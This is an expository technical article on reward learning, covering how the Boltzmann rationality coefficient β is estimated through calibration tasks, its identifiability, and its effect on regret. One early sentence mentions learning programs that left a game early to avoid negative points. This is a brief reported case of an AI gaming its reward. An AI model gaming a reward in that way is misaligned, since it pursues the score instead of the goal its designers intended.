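# Inferring a person's rationality from calibration tasks, and when such calibration is impractical

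## Learning a reward from behaviour, and the coefficient that stands for rationality

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that estimates what people want from their actions or their answers to questions. Engineers use it when they cannot specify the goal themselves. Its persistent difficulty is that people make mistakes. Suppose a driver brakes late at a red light. She may like speed and accept a hard stop in exchange, or she may want a gentle ride and have misjudged the distance. An observer, such as a program that will later drive for her, can choose between these explanations only with some estimate of how reliably she does what she wants. The late stop is strong evidence that she likes speed if she rarely errs, but weak evidence of her preferences if she errs often.

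Reward-learning systems usually represent that view as a single number, the rationality coefficient β. Most of them assume a value for β, but a researcher can measure it with a calibration task. The researcher gives the driver a task for which the correct behaviour is already known, and looks at how far the driver departs from it.

### Reward functions and three ways to inform a learner

A reward function is a rule that gives every outcome or action a number, higher for what the person wants more. The driver's might give 1 point for each second at speed and take away 3 for a hard stop and 1,000 for a collision. The total reward of a drive is the sum of its points. Writing such a rule by hand is harder than it looks, because the rule can reward behaviour its writer didn't intend. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention learning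 programs that left a game early because staying in it risked negative points.

This is why researchers want to learn the rule from people. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many types of feedback share one structure. The person chooses from a set of options, and each option stands for some behaviour of the robot. To interpret the choice, the robot needs to know what the options were and which behaviour each one stands for. Three of these feedback types matter most for work on calibration.

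In a demonstration, the person performs the task, such as driving. Jeon and colleagues treat the options as all the drives the driver could have made. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) instead treats each action as a separate choice, because nobody can choose a whole drive in advance when chance affects what happens on the road.

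In a comparison, the driver watches two recorded drives and picks the better one, so the observer knows what the options were. In a demonstration, the observer has to guess the options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference.

Even a single press of a self-driving car's emergency stop button is evidence of what the driver prefers, because she could have left the button alone. Pressing it suggests that she prefers the drive so far, followed by standing still, to the drive the car was about to complete. Ghosal and colleagues give her a finer choice by showing her the planned drive and letting her pick when it should end.

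### The Boltzmann-rational model

The observer now needs a rule that connects rewards to choices and leaves room for mistakes. Nearly all of this literature uses the same one. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its reward). For two options A and B, with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, that gives

$$P(A) = \frac{\exp(\beta r_A)}{\exp(\beta r_A)+\exp(\beta r_B)} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(r_A-r_B))}.$$

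Only the gap between the two rewards counts. Let A be better than B by 1. At β = 0 the person picks A 50% of the time, which is a coin toss. At β = 1 she picks it 73% of the time, and at β = 5, 99.3% of the time. As β grows without limit she never misses. The size of the gap matters as much as β does:

| How much better A is | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 55% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 99.3% |
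| 3 | 50% | 95% | over 99.99% |

So the model assumes that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The table also shows 73% twice because the formula uses only the product of β and the gap. A β of 5 therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the scale of the rewards. For the same reason, it is hard to distinguish how much a person cares from how reliably she chooses by looking only at her behaviour.

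The observer infers a reward from behaviour by applying Bayes' rule to the formula. Suppose two hypotheses about the driver start out equally likely: braking late is worth 1 more to her than braking early, or it is worth 1 less. She then brakes late once. If the observer assumes β = 1, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 73%, and with β = 5 it rises to 99.3%. With β = 0 it stays at 50%, because the observer assumes she chooses at random, so her choice carries no information about what she wants.

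Suppose the driver is in fact the cautious one, with a true β of 1. She will brake late by mistake at about 27 of every 100 lights. A single one of these late stops will make the observer who assumed a β of 5 almost certain, wrongly, that she is not cautious. Underestimating β is a milder error. If her true β is 5 and the observer assumes 1, the observer needs five late stops to reach the confidence that one would have justified.

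The other feedback types need small changes. In a demonstration, an action's value depends on what it leads to. For example, lifting the foot at 100 metres affects what is still possible at 20. So Ghosal and colleagues put the long-run value of each action (its reward now plus what the person can expect afterwards if she keeps choosing noisily) into the exponent, and multiply the probabilities of all the actions in the drive. For a stop, the probability of picking moment *t* is proportional to exp(β × the reward of the drive up to *t*).

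### Where the model came from, and the habit of fixing β

The formula is much older than reward learning. Kaufmann and colleagues trace this family of models to Thurstone's 1927 work in psychology and connect it with Bradley and Terry's model of paired comparisons (1952) and Luce's theory of choice (1959). Economists know the formula as the logit model and often write λ for the coefficient. In one standard derivation, a person perceives each option's worth with some random error and picks whichever option looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, this gives exactly the exponential formula.

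Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann form another way. Suppose the observer knows only that the person's choices fall short of the best possible reward by ε on average. The distribution that assumes nothing further about her (the one with maximum entropy) has the Boltzmann form, and a larger ε corresponds to a lower β.

Early work on inferring rewards from demonstrations assumed perfect demonstrators. As Ghosal and colleagues recount, the field soon moved to noisy ones, and several groups arrived at the Boltzmann model in 2007 and 2008 for different reasons. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality describes an inability to maximise the true reward and does not model learning. A single value of β therefore cannot describe a driver who improves with practice.

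These derivations support the shape of the formula but don't supply a value for β, and researchers have mostly picked one. Ghosal and colleagues sort the earlier papers into two groups. Some papers leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. This group includes the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues that became a standard reference for training from human comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this paper did allow for carelessness in another way, by assuming that people answer completely at random 10% of the time. Other papers choose a fixed value, often by rule of thumb, and use it for every feedback type. Ghosal and colleagues place the paper by Jeon and colleagues in this second group, although that paper's formula for combining several signals allows a separate β for each.

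Using one value of β for every kind of feedback can mislead an observer in practice. A driver with an awkward joystick may give a poor demonstration but easily tell which of two recorded drives is better. Her β should therefore be higher for comparisons than for demonstrations, and an observer who uses the same β for both will rely too much on her demonstrations relative to her comparisons.

Using a single β chosen in advance is still common. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most current Bayesian methods for learning from demonstrations still require the designer to specify β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that β is typically a constant when language models are trained on human comparisons, as if all annotators were equally reliable on all questions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment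 Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same β in its formulas for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. One exception is *MAVRL* (2026), which simulates demonstrations and comparisons with separate coefficients and generates stops by a different rule, based on how much reward the behaviour has already lost.

### Regret, random error and systematic bias

Whether a wrong β does harm depends on what the system does with the reward it learns. The usual yardstick is regret: the reward lost by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one. Ghosal and colleagues put it on a fixed scale,

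$$\text{regret} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{learned}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{true}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

where each *R* is a score under the person's true reward function. $R_{\text{true}}$ is the score of the best behaviour, $R_{\text{learned}}$ that of the behaviour which is best according to the learned function, and $R_{\text{random}}$ that of acting at random. If the best drive earns 100 points, a random one 20 and the drive based on the learned reward 80, the regret is 0.25. Zero means that nothing was lost, and 1 means that the system might as well have acted at random. The measure ignores errors in the reward numbers that make no difference to behaviour. That is reasonable for a car, whose passenger cares how it drives.

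The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, so they average out with enough data. The cautious driver with a β of 1 brakes late at roughly 27 lights in 100, so after 100 lights even an observer with a poor value of β can tell that she prefers to brake early. A systematic bias, by contrast, is an error in the same direction each time. For example, the driver may want a gentle ride but be short-sighted, giving no weight to the discomfort of a hard stop until it is a second away. She then brakes late at 90 lights in 100, and the more lights the observer sees, the more certain the observer becomes that she likes speed. Lowering β only slows the move towards this wrong conclusion, and setting it to 0 prevents it only because the observer then learns nothing.

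Biases affect comparisons too. Kaufmann and colleagues describe how people decide differently when the same outcome is presented as a loss rather than a gain.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, modelled different biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. This standard planning equation values a situation by the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of what follows. A steeper discount produces short-sightedness, and distorted odds produce optimism. Using simulated people whose true rewards they knew, they found that treating a biased person as merely noisy can be worse for inferring rewards than ignoring the behaviour and keeping one's prior guess.

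They also found that bias can help an observer who models it correctly. In their driving example, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way however much she likes speed, so her driving does not reveal her preference. A short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't. A known kind of error can therefore reveal more about a person's reward than flawless behaviour, which makes it more useful to find out how a given person errs.

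### Two forms of calibration task

Calibration here resembles calibrating a thermometer in ice water, where someone already knows the right reading. It is unrelated to the calibration of a forecaster, whose 70% predictions should come true 70% of the time. Rationality here means only success in pursuing a given reward, so a driver with a high β may want something foolish. The coefficient β describes a person at a particular task with particular controls, so a sensible driver may have a low β because the steering wheel sticks.

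The target task comes after calibration and requires the system to learn the person's own reward, which nobody knows in advance. One form of calibration task therefore uses an assigned reward, which the researcher gives the person to pursue instead of her own. Ghosal and colleagues used a grid of coloured tiles and told participants how many points each colour was worth. Participants gave demonstrations by steering a marker across the grid, or comparisons by judging which of two routes was better under those values. Because the researchers knew the points, they could look for the β that made a participant's choices most probable, separately for demonstrations and comparisons.

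Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes people adopt the reward a researcher gives them. It also assumes that the β measured on coloured tiles still holds when people pursue their own aims. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this kind of calibration infeasible for most tasks.

The other form compares a person's actions with known best actions. *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that learn by acting while a person corrects them. Each correction, called a corrective label, is the action the robot should have taken at a given moment. An earlier paper on the same method, *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021), illustrates the principle with a simulated car that has to reach a goal. The correct steering angle at any moment is the difference between the car's heading and the direction of the goal,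 so each label can be compared with a right answer. The experimenters invented teachers who steered too late, too early or too far, and tested whether a program could undo these flaws in their labels.

This form of calibration records the direction of a person's errors and need not yield a β. If a teacher always turns the wheel half a second late, an assigned-reward task would give her a lower β, and the system would give less weight to all her labels. If the delay is known, the system can instead shift her labels half a second earlier and use them.

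## What a calibration task reveals, in theory

A researcher needs a special task to measure β because a person's ordinary behaviour does not determine it. Suppose one observer believes that a driver values a gentle stop 2 points more than a hard one and that her β is 0.5, while another believes that the difference is 1 point and her β is 1. The difference multiplied by β is 1 in both cases, so both observers expect her to stop gently at 73% of lights. If the first observer assigns rewards that are double the second's throughout, the two will also agree about every other choice between fixed options, and watching more of these choices cannot show which of them is right.

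A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. In comparisons, the product of β and the reward gap is identifiable, but neither factor is on its own. In the random-error version of the model, which Kaufmann and colleagues use, doubling β, doubling the reward or halving the error has the same effect.

An observer who already knows β can learn much more about the reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), citing a proof by Skalse and colleagues, explains that each choice probability then corresponds to exactly one difference in reward. If the driver prefers drive A to drive B 73% of the time and her β is 1, then A is worth 1 more to her than B. Enough comparisons determine the total reward of every drive, up to a constant added to all of them. They may still not determine the reward function, because two functions can distribute reward differently among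 the moments of a drive and give every drive the same total.

A car with plenty of data that only has to find the best drive doesn't need to know the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best drive unchanged. The scale matters when the observer has little data and has fixed in advance how large the rewards can be, because β then determines how much a single choice should change the observer's beliefs. It also matters when a system has to weigh the driver's reward against something else, such as the nuisance of asking her another question. The ratio between two βs is easier to learn than either β alone. An observer with enough data can learn the reward multiplied by one β from comparisons and the same reward multiplied by another β from emergency stops, then work out how much more reliable she is at one than at the other without knowing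 either β.

In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues make the stronger claim that estimating β requires a calibration reward, because β is otherwise not identifiable. They cite *Preselection Bandits* (Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2020), which studies programs, such as search engines, that shortlist options for a user to choose from. In that model, each option has a utility *v*, and the user picks it with probability proportional to $v^\gamma$, where γ is the user's "degree of preciseness". Utilities of 4 and 1 with γ = 1 give an 80% chance of picking the better option, and so do utilities of 2 and 1 with γ = 2. If the reward is the logarithm of *v*, this is the Boltzmann formula with γ in place of β.

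Bengs and Hüllermeier observe that the utilities and γ are "not separately identifiable" and that fixing γ makes the utilities identifiable. This supports a weaker conclusion than the survey's. Some information must come from outside the choices, such as an assigned reward or a restriction on the size of the unknown rewards. Ghosal and colleagues themselves mention that one could fit β to feedback about an unknown reward by averaging over the possible rewards, but this can determine β only to the extent that the possible rewards are limited in scale.

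### What remains without the Boltzmann formula

So far the observer has assumed the Boltzmann formula and has had only one number left to find. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without assuming any such formula. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They also assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help.

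The observer still learns nothing about the reward, because for any reward function, some planner turns it into exactly the behaviour observed. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs that behaviour. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, some reward function compatible with everything it has observed makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

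A planner that ignores its reward looks contrived, and scientists usually dismiss contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Most of the paper argues that this doesn't work here. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Applied to the driver, it offers three odd explanations:

- She wants nothing, and her braking is a fixed habit.
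- She gets a point for doing exactly what she does at each moment, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She loses a point for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any correct explanation has to reproduce the driver's behaviour when run as a program, so it cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. Each of these three adds only a few lines to that program, so all three are close to the shortest explanations possible. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that is equally accurate and only about two minus signs longer. If the explanation is that she wants gentle stops and pursues them with moderate skill, the opposite is that she hates gentle stops and pursues the reverse of what she wants with the same skill.

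Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd explanations are short, given a reasonable programming language. The language has to be reasonable because someone could design one in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the odd ones. In support, they point out that a full account of a person would have to record the exact strength of every bias, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, between cultures and even with themselves. Even without the conjecture, the mirror image is enough to leave the observer unsure whether the driver likes gentle stops or hates them.

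Armstrong and Mindermann also answer several proposed ways around their theorem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the habit explanation, which runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner fails too, because each odd explanation has one half that is trivially simple. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex excludes all three odd explanations, but the observer can then explain some situations by habit and the rest by a taste for doing what one does, in whatever proportion makes the halves equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most suggestions of this kind seemed to come from a wish to escape the theorem rather than from an understanding of planners and rewards.

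A more natural objection is that people infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share assumptions about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. Another response is to examine the person's reasoning directly. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and decides to stay in the hand. She may want his money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. Different calculations can thus lead to the same move, but reading them would help only if the observer knew what the quantities in them represented.

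In practice, the theorem restricts reward learning less than it seems to. A researcher who adopts the Boltzmann formula with a β of 0 or more has already made a normative assumption that rules out the mirror image, a person with the opposite rewards who favours the worse options. If the researcher also lets rewards depend only on a few features, such as the colours of tiles, that rules out a reward for simply doing whatever the person does. The scale of the rewards is still undetermined.

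A calibration task can test part of this assumption. If the researcher tells the driver to stop gently and she does so at most lights, she is neither perverse nor a creature of habit, at least with that goal. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the researcher has seen what her planner does with one reward function. Under their theorem, she could still have a planner that pursues the assigned reward sensibly and her own perversely. Calibration therefore replaces an assumption about how rational she is with an assumption that her rationality carries over from one reward to another. This is worthwhile because the researcher can partly check the new assumption by assigning several different rewards.

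### From an assigned reward to an estimate

The procedure of Ghosal and colleagues has four steps:

1. The researcher writes down a reward function $r'$ and explains it to the person, for example that a red tile earns 0.6 and a blue one loses 0.8.
2. The person gives feedback as if $r'$ were her own goal.
3. For each possible β, the researcher computes how probable the Boltzmann formula makes her answers under $r'$.
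4. The researcher keeps the β that makes them most probable, which statisticians call the maximum-likelihood estimate.

Ghosal and colleagues assigned four randomly chosen rewards in their simulations and collected five responses to each, so every estimate of β used 20 responses of one feedback type.

The third step requires a probability for each feedback type. For a comparison, the Boltzmann formula for two options gives this probability, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the total rewards assigned to the two drives.

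For an emergency stop, with $r'_{0:t}$ as the reward collected up to moment *t* and *T* as the last moment, it is

$$P(t \mid r',\beta)=\frac{\exp(\beta\, r'_{0:t})}{\sum_{k=0}^{T}\exp(\beta\, r'_{0:k})}.$$

For a person with a β of 1.10, each extra point triples the odds of choosing one moment over another to end a drive. If a planned drive's running total is 0, 1, 2 and then −1 at four successive moments, she ends it at the third moment, when the total is highest, 67.5% of the time. She ends it at the second moment 22.5% of the time, at the first 7.5% and at the fourth 2.5%.

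For a demonstration, with $a_t$ as the action taken in situation $s_t$, the probability is

$$P(\text{drive} \mid r',\beta)=\prod_t \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s_t,a_t))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, Q(s_t,b))}.$$

Here *b* runs over the actions open to her, and *Q* is the long-run value of an action:

$$Q(s,a)=r'(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\mathbb{E}_a[\,Q(s,a)-\log \pi(a\mid s)\,].$$

The discount γ (unrelated to the preciseness of Bengs and Hüllermeier) makes later rewards count for less, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and π is the probability that she takes an action. The last term raises the value of situations that leave several good actions open. Because β appears both in the exponent and through π, the best β has no simple formula, but a computer can easily search for it because it is a single number.

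This formula also affects whether β can be separated from the size of the reward. In the version Ghosal and colleagues print, the credit for open options has a weight of 1 whatever β is. Doubling the reward and halving β then changes the predicted demonstrations, so in theory enough demonstrations could separate the two. But the separation would depend on an arbitrary choice of weight, and the researcher would learn nothing about the driver from it. If the weight is 1/β, as is common in models of this family, doubling the reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, as it does for comparisons and stops.

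### How much 20 answers can tell

Suppose the researcher shows the driver 20 pairs of recorded drives. In each pair one drive is better by exactly 1 point under the assigned reward, and she picks the better one 15 times. The probability of her answers is

$$L(\beta)=p^{15}(1-p)^{5},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta)}.$$

*L* is largest when the predicted share of right answers equals the actual share, so p = 15/20 = 0.75. The odds of a right answer are then 3 to 1, and β = ln 3, or about 1.10.

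With *n* comparisons and a gap of *g*, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,g^2\,p(1-p)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{20\times 0.75\times 0.25}}\approx 0.52.$$

The 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.1. At the lower end, the driver would answer 52% of comparisons correctly, barely better than chance, and at the upper end she would answer 89% correctly. Twenty comparisons of this kind show little more than that she isn't guessing. If she got 150 right out of 200, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 0.8 to 1.4.

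Adding comparisons is not the only way to sharpen the estimate. The researcher knows the rewards, and so can choose how hard the comparisons are. For a driver whose true β is 1.10, a set of 20 gives the following:

| Gap in each comparison | Right answers expected | Standard error of β | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 2.2 | practically none |
| 1 | 75% | 0.52 | 0.3% |
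| 2 | 90% | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 99.6% | estimate usually infinite | 92% |

Everyone looks like a guesser when the drives are nearly equal, and nearly everyone looks perfect when they are very different. The standard error is smallest at gaps between the drives where the person is right about nine times in ten, but the researcher cannot know those gaps in advance.

If the driver gets 20 out of 20, raising β always makes her answers more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. A system that used that estimate would assume her next choice couldn't be wrong. The data do support a lower limit, since a person with a β below 1.8 would get all 20 right less than 5% of the time. To get a finite estimate, the researcher has to add a prior, a judgement made before the test about which values of β are plausible.

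With so little data, the prior has a large effect. If the researcher starts from an exponential prior, which treats larger values as less plausible, the most probable β after a perfect score is 2.9 when the prior's mean is 1 and 4.6 when it is 5. Data from earlier participants could provide a better-founded prior. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which presents an interface for collecting several types of human feedback, proposes using measurements from different user groups and tasks in this way. At the other extreme, a person who guesses will get fewer than 10 out of 20 right about 41% of the time. The estimate of β is then negative, or 0 if the researcher allows only values of 0 or more.

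Comparisons that all have the same gap also cannot test the Boltzmann formula. A driver who judges perfectly but stops paying attention half the time, and then guesses, will also get 75% right. If the gap increases to 2, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.10 predicts 90% right answers, while the inattentive driver stays at 75%. A calibration task with several gaps can therefore reveal that no single β describes a person, before anyone relies on one.

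### Taking β to the target task

The estimate describes the driver only while she pursues the researcher's points. Using it to learn her own reward requires the two assumptions already mentioned, that she adopts the assigned reward and that her β stays the same. It also requires both rewards to be in the same units.

The estimate will be too low if the participant cares less about the assigned reward than about her own goals. Suppose the driver's β is 2.2 for things she cares about, but each assigned point matters to her only half as much as a point of her own. She will choose as if her β were 1.1, and the system will later give her real choices too little weight, which is a milder error than giving them too much. If a prize makes her concentrate harder in the test than she does in her car, the estimate will be too high. The researcher can also mistake a preference for an error, since a participant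 who dislikes red may avoid red tiles that the assigned reward makes valuable.

There are good reasons to doubt that β stays constant. Kaufmann and colleagues write that people's answers can become more accurate as they get used to a task and to the way of giving feedback, and less accurate when they are tired, bored or faced with too many options. Calibration normally comes first, so practice would make the measured β too low for the target task and fatigue would make it too high. They call for more work on how rationality varies in this way, and mention a study by Daniels-Koch and Freedman that lets β depend on the question as well as on the person answering.

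If the person's errors are systematic, β can also change with the reward. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, β varied across assigned rewards for over-optimistic people but stayed much the same for short-sighted people. A researcher can detect such a change by assigning several rewards and comparing the estimates, provided that the person's own reward resembles the assigned ones.

The assumption about units is the easiest of the three to miss. An estimated β of 1.10 means 1.10 per assigned point. If the researcher had announced the same rewards in hundredths of a point, the driver could have behaved identically and the estimate would have been 0.011. The driver's own reward has no announced points, so the researcher has to decide how large it can be before applying the measured β to it.

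Ghosal and colleagues do this by allowing only rewards of unit length. In their grid, a reward function is a list of four numbers, one for each tile colour, whose squares must add up to 1. Values of 3, 4, 0 and 0, for example, become 0.6, 0.8, 0 and 0. The rule applies to the assigned rewards and to the 1,000 candidates the program considers for the person's own reward. Doubling a reward produces a list of length 2, which is not among the candidates, so the program can no longer offset a larger reward with a smaller β. In principle, the rule also removes the need for an assigned reward if the person follows the Boltzmann formula. In the example above, enough varied comparisons reveal β × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), and the length of that list is β.

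The rule fixes the units by assuming that the person cares equally about every task. Suppose a participant's β on the assigned reward is 2, but she cares half as much about her own preferences among the colours. In the target task she will behave like someone with a unit-length reward and a β of 1. If two routes differ by 1 on the unit-length scale, she will pick the better one 73% of the time, but the system predicts 88%. It therefore gives her choices too much weight, and it cannot correct this mistake from her choices alone.

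Length is also only one measure of how much someone cares. The lists (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) both have a length of about 1. Under the first, all colours are worth the same, so a person has no reason to prefer one of two equally long routes. Under the second, the best and worst colours differ by 1.42. A researcher could instead scale each list so that its largest number is 1. The list (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) would become (0.75, 1, 0, 0), and the same behaviour would imply a β one fifth lower, while the β for (1, 0, 0, 0) would stay the same. A person who has the same β for these two rewards under one convention therefore has two different values under the other.

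Rewards for coloured tiles share a unit because each is measured per tile, but a driving reward adds up quantities with different units, such as speed and the sharpness of braking. Recording speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second divides its weight by 3.6, which changes the length of the weight vector even though the driver's preferences haven't changed.

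## Simulated people who err at random

To test calibration on a simulated person, a researcher programs her to follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, chooses her β and her reward, and then compares the observer's conclusions with those values. Ghosal and colleagues ran this test before moving on to simulated people with systematic biases and to human participants in the same grids. Because a simulated person adopts any assigned reward at once and her β never drifts, the results show how much a measured β helps under the best possible conditions.

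### The grids and the three observers

The simulated person moves across a 10-by-10 grid of tiles towards a goal in the bottom-right corner. Each tile has one of four colours, and she collects the value of a colour when she lands on it. With a noise level of 0.1, her moves sometimes go astray. The observer is a program that is given the grid but not the values, and it evaluates 1,000 candidate rewards, all of unit length.

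After estimating β from 20 calibration responses, the observer gets only five responses in the target task. It uses them to work out how probable each candidate reward function is, averages the candidates weighted by probability, and plans the best behaviour for that average.

Ghosal and colleagues compared three versions of the observer that differ only in β. The fitted version uses the estimate from calibration, the default version sets β to 1, and the oracle version uses the true value. They varied the person's true β and tested demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops separately, averaging over ten randomly drawn rewards.

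The mean error in the estimated β was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops. Ghosal and colleagues call this highly accurate, but they don't state which true values of β they averaged over, or whether the errors are absolute or squared. These omissions matter most for comparisons. Even if all 20 comparisons had the ideal gap, the standard error would be about a third of β, and the typical absolute error about a quarter of β. A mean absolute error of 0.06 is therefore plausible if β is around 0.2, but not if it is 1 or more. The figure for demonstrations is easier to believe because each demonstration contains many separate moves.

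Calibration helped mainly when the default β would have overestimated the person's rationality. When the simulated person was very noisy, the default version had much higher regret than the fitted version, which did about as well as the oracle. When the person's β was above 1, so that the default was too low, all three had similar regret.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

Suppose the observer considers two equally likely rewards. Under one, route A is worth 1 point more than route B, and under the other it is worth 1 point less. The person errs one time in four, so her true β is 1.10. After one answer, an observer who knows this will give odds of 3 to 1 for the reward the answer favours. An observer who assumes a β of 5 will give odds of 148 to 1, even though the answer favours the wrong reward a quarter of the time.

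Those odds matter if the observer can either act now or ask again. Suppose acting gains 1 point if the guess is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. At 3 to 1, acting would lose 1.75 points on average, so the observer asks again. At 148 to 1, acting appears to gain 0.93 points, so the overconfident observer acts and loses 1.75 points on average. An observer who assumes a β of 0.5 gets odds of only 1.6 to 1 and asks again, though this takes a few more questions than necessary.

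More answers soon correct an overconfident observer if the two rewards are exact opposites, because each mistake cancels one correct answer. They do not help if one candidate reward makes the person indifferent. Suppose the true reward makes one route better by 1 point in every comparison, while a rival reward gives all colours the same value, so that routes of equal length are worth the same. The person picks the better route three times out of four. The odds between the two candidates then depend on the assumed β as follows:

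| Assumed β | After 4 answers, 1 of them wrong | After 20 answers, 5 of them wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 for the true reward | 1.6 to 1 for |
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 for | 6.6 to 1 for |
| 1.10 (correct) | 1.7 to 1 for | 14 to 1 for |
| 2 | 1.3 to 1 for | 3.8 to 1 for |
| 3 | 1.5 to 1 against | 8.2 to 1 against |
| 5 | 9.5 to 1 against | 79,000 to 1 against |

Every underestimate above 0 still favours the true reward, but less strongly. An overestimate of more than about 2.4 makes the observer conclude that she doesn't care which route she takes, since someone so reliable would otherwise have made fewer mistakes. Further answers strengthen this false conclusion. Because every candidate reward has unit length, an observer that decides she cares little about the colours it has asked about must also conclude that she cares strongly about something else.

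Underestimating β barely affected regret, but it did raise the error in the learned values, which Ghosal and colleagues measured as the squared distance between the learned and true values of the four colours. They explain that adding a constant to all the values can leave the best behaviour unchanged. Averaging can also change the values without changing the best behaviour. When the assumed β is low, many candidates remain plausible, and the average of many unit-length lists is shorter than 1. If the true values are (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and the average is (0.3, 0.4, 0, 0), the squared error is 0.25, but the best route is the same under both lists. For comparisons, when the candidates start out equally likely and cover all directions evenly, lowering an already small β shortens the average and hardly changes its direction.

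### Three propositions about a wrong β

Ghosal and colleagues support the asymmetry with three short propositions. Their proofs are weaker than their practical advice, which is to choose a low estimate of rationality when no accurate one is available.

They begin with a person who never errs, and claim that her true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the observer assumes, meaning that no other reward makes her choices more probable. If this were correct, underestimating a perfect person's rationality would be harmless. But the printed proof compares only exp(β × the reward of her choice). The Boltzmann formula divides this term by a sum over all the options, and that sum also depends on the reward.

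Suppose a red tile is worth 1 to her and a blue tile 0.9, and the observer assumes a β of 1. The probability that she picks red is 52% under this true reward, but 73% under a rival reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue. The rival therefore fits a choice of red better, and scaling both rewards to unit length widens the difference. If she picks red ten times out of ten, the odds reach 27 to 1 in favour of the rival. A system that adopted the rival would still choose correctly between one red tile and one blue one, since red is worth more under both rewards, but it would wrongly choose one red tile over two blue ones, which are worth 1.8 to her and nothing under the rival.

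Still, a perfect person's answer to a single comparison can at most double a rival reward's odds against the true reward. She picks the option that is best under her true reward, and the formula gives that option at least as much probability as the other, so at least 50%. There is no such limit when a person makes a mistake, as the table above shows.

The next proposition is that the observer becomes more confident as the assumed β increases. Ghosal and colleagues measure confidence by entropy, which is highest when all candidate rewards are equally probable and falls as the probability concentrates on a few. Their argument covers the two extremes. When β is 0, the observer's beliefs don't change. As β goes to infinity, the probability goes to zero for every reward under which the person's choice was not the best option.

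The proposition is false as a general rule, because confidence can fall as β rises. Suppose the two rewards from the last example start out equally likely and the person picks red once. The probability of the rival is 58% if the observer assumes a β of 1, 62% at 3, 58% again at 10, and 50% at 50. It falls back to 50% because an almost perfect person would pick red under either reward. The danger lies at the end point, where the proposition still holds. If she has made a single mistake, and some candidate makes that mistaken choice the best one, an observer who assumes perfection permanently rules out her true reward.

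The last proposition is about how fast this happens. When a person picks an option that is worse than the best by a gap *g*, Ghosal and colleagues show that

$$P(\text{her choice}\mid r^*,\hat\beta)\le \exp(-\hat\beta g),$$

where $r^*$ is her true reward and $\hat\beta$ the assumed coefficient. This is correct, but it is an upper bound, and they state the result as if the probability itself had to fall exponentially. In a comparison it does fall steadily. With a gap of 1 it goes from 50% at a β of 0 to 27% at a β of 1 and 0.7% at a β of 5.

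With more options, the probability of a mistake can rise with β before it falls. Suppose a person has ten options, one worth 1, one worth 0.9 and eight worth 0, and she picks the second best. The probability of that choice is 10% at a β of 0, 35% at a β of 3, 27% at a β of 10 and 0.7% at a β of 50. Her choice is a mistake, but it is also good evidence that she wasn't choosing at random. An observer who sets β very low to be safe ignores that evidence.

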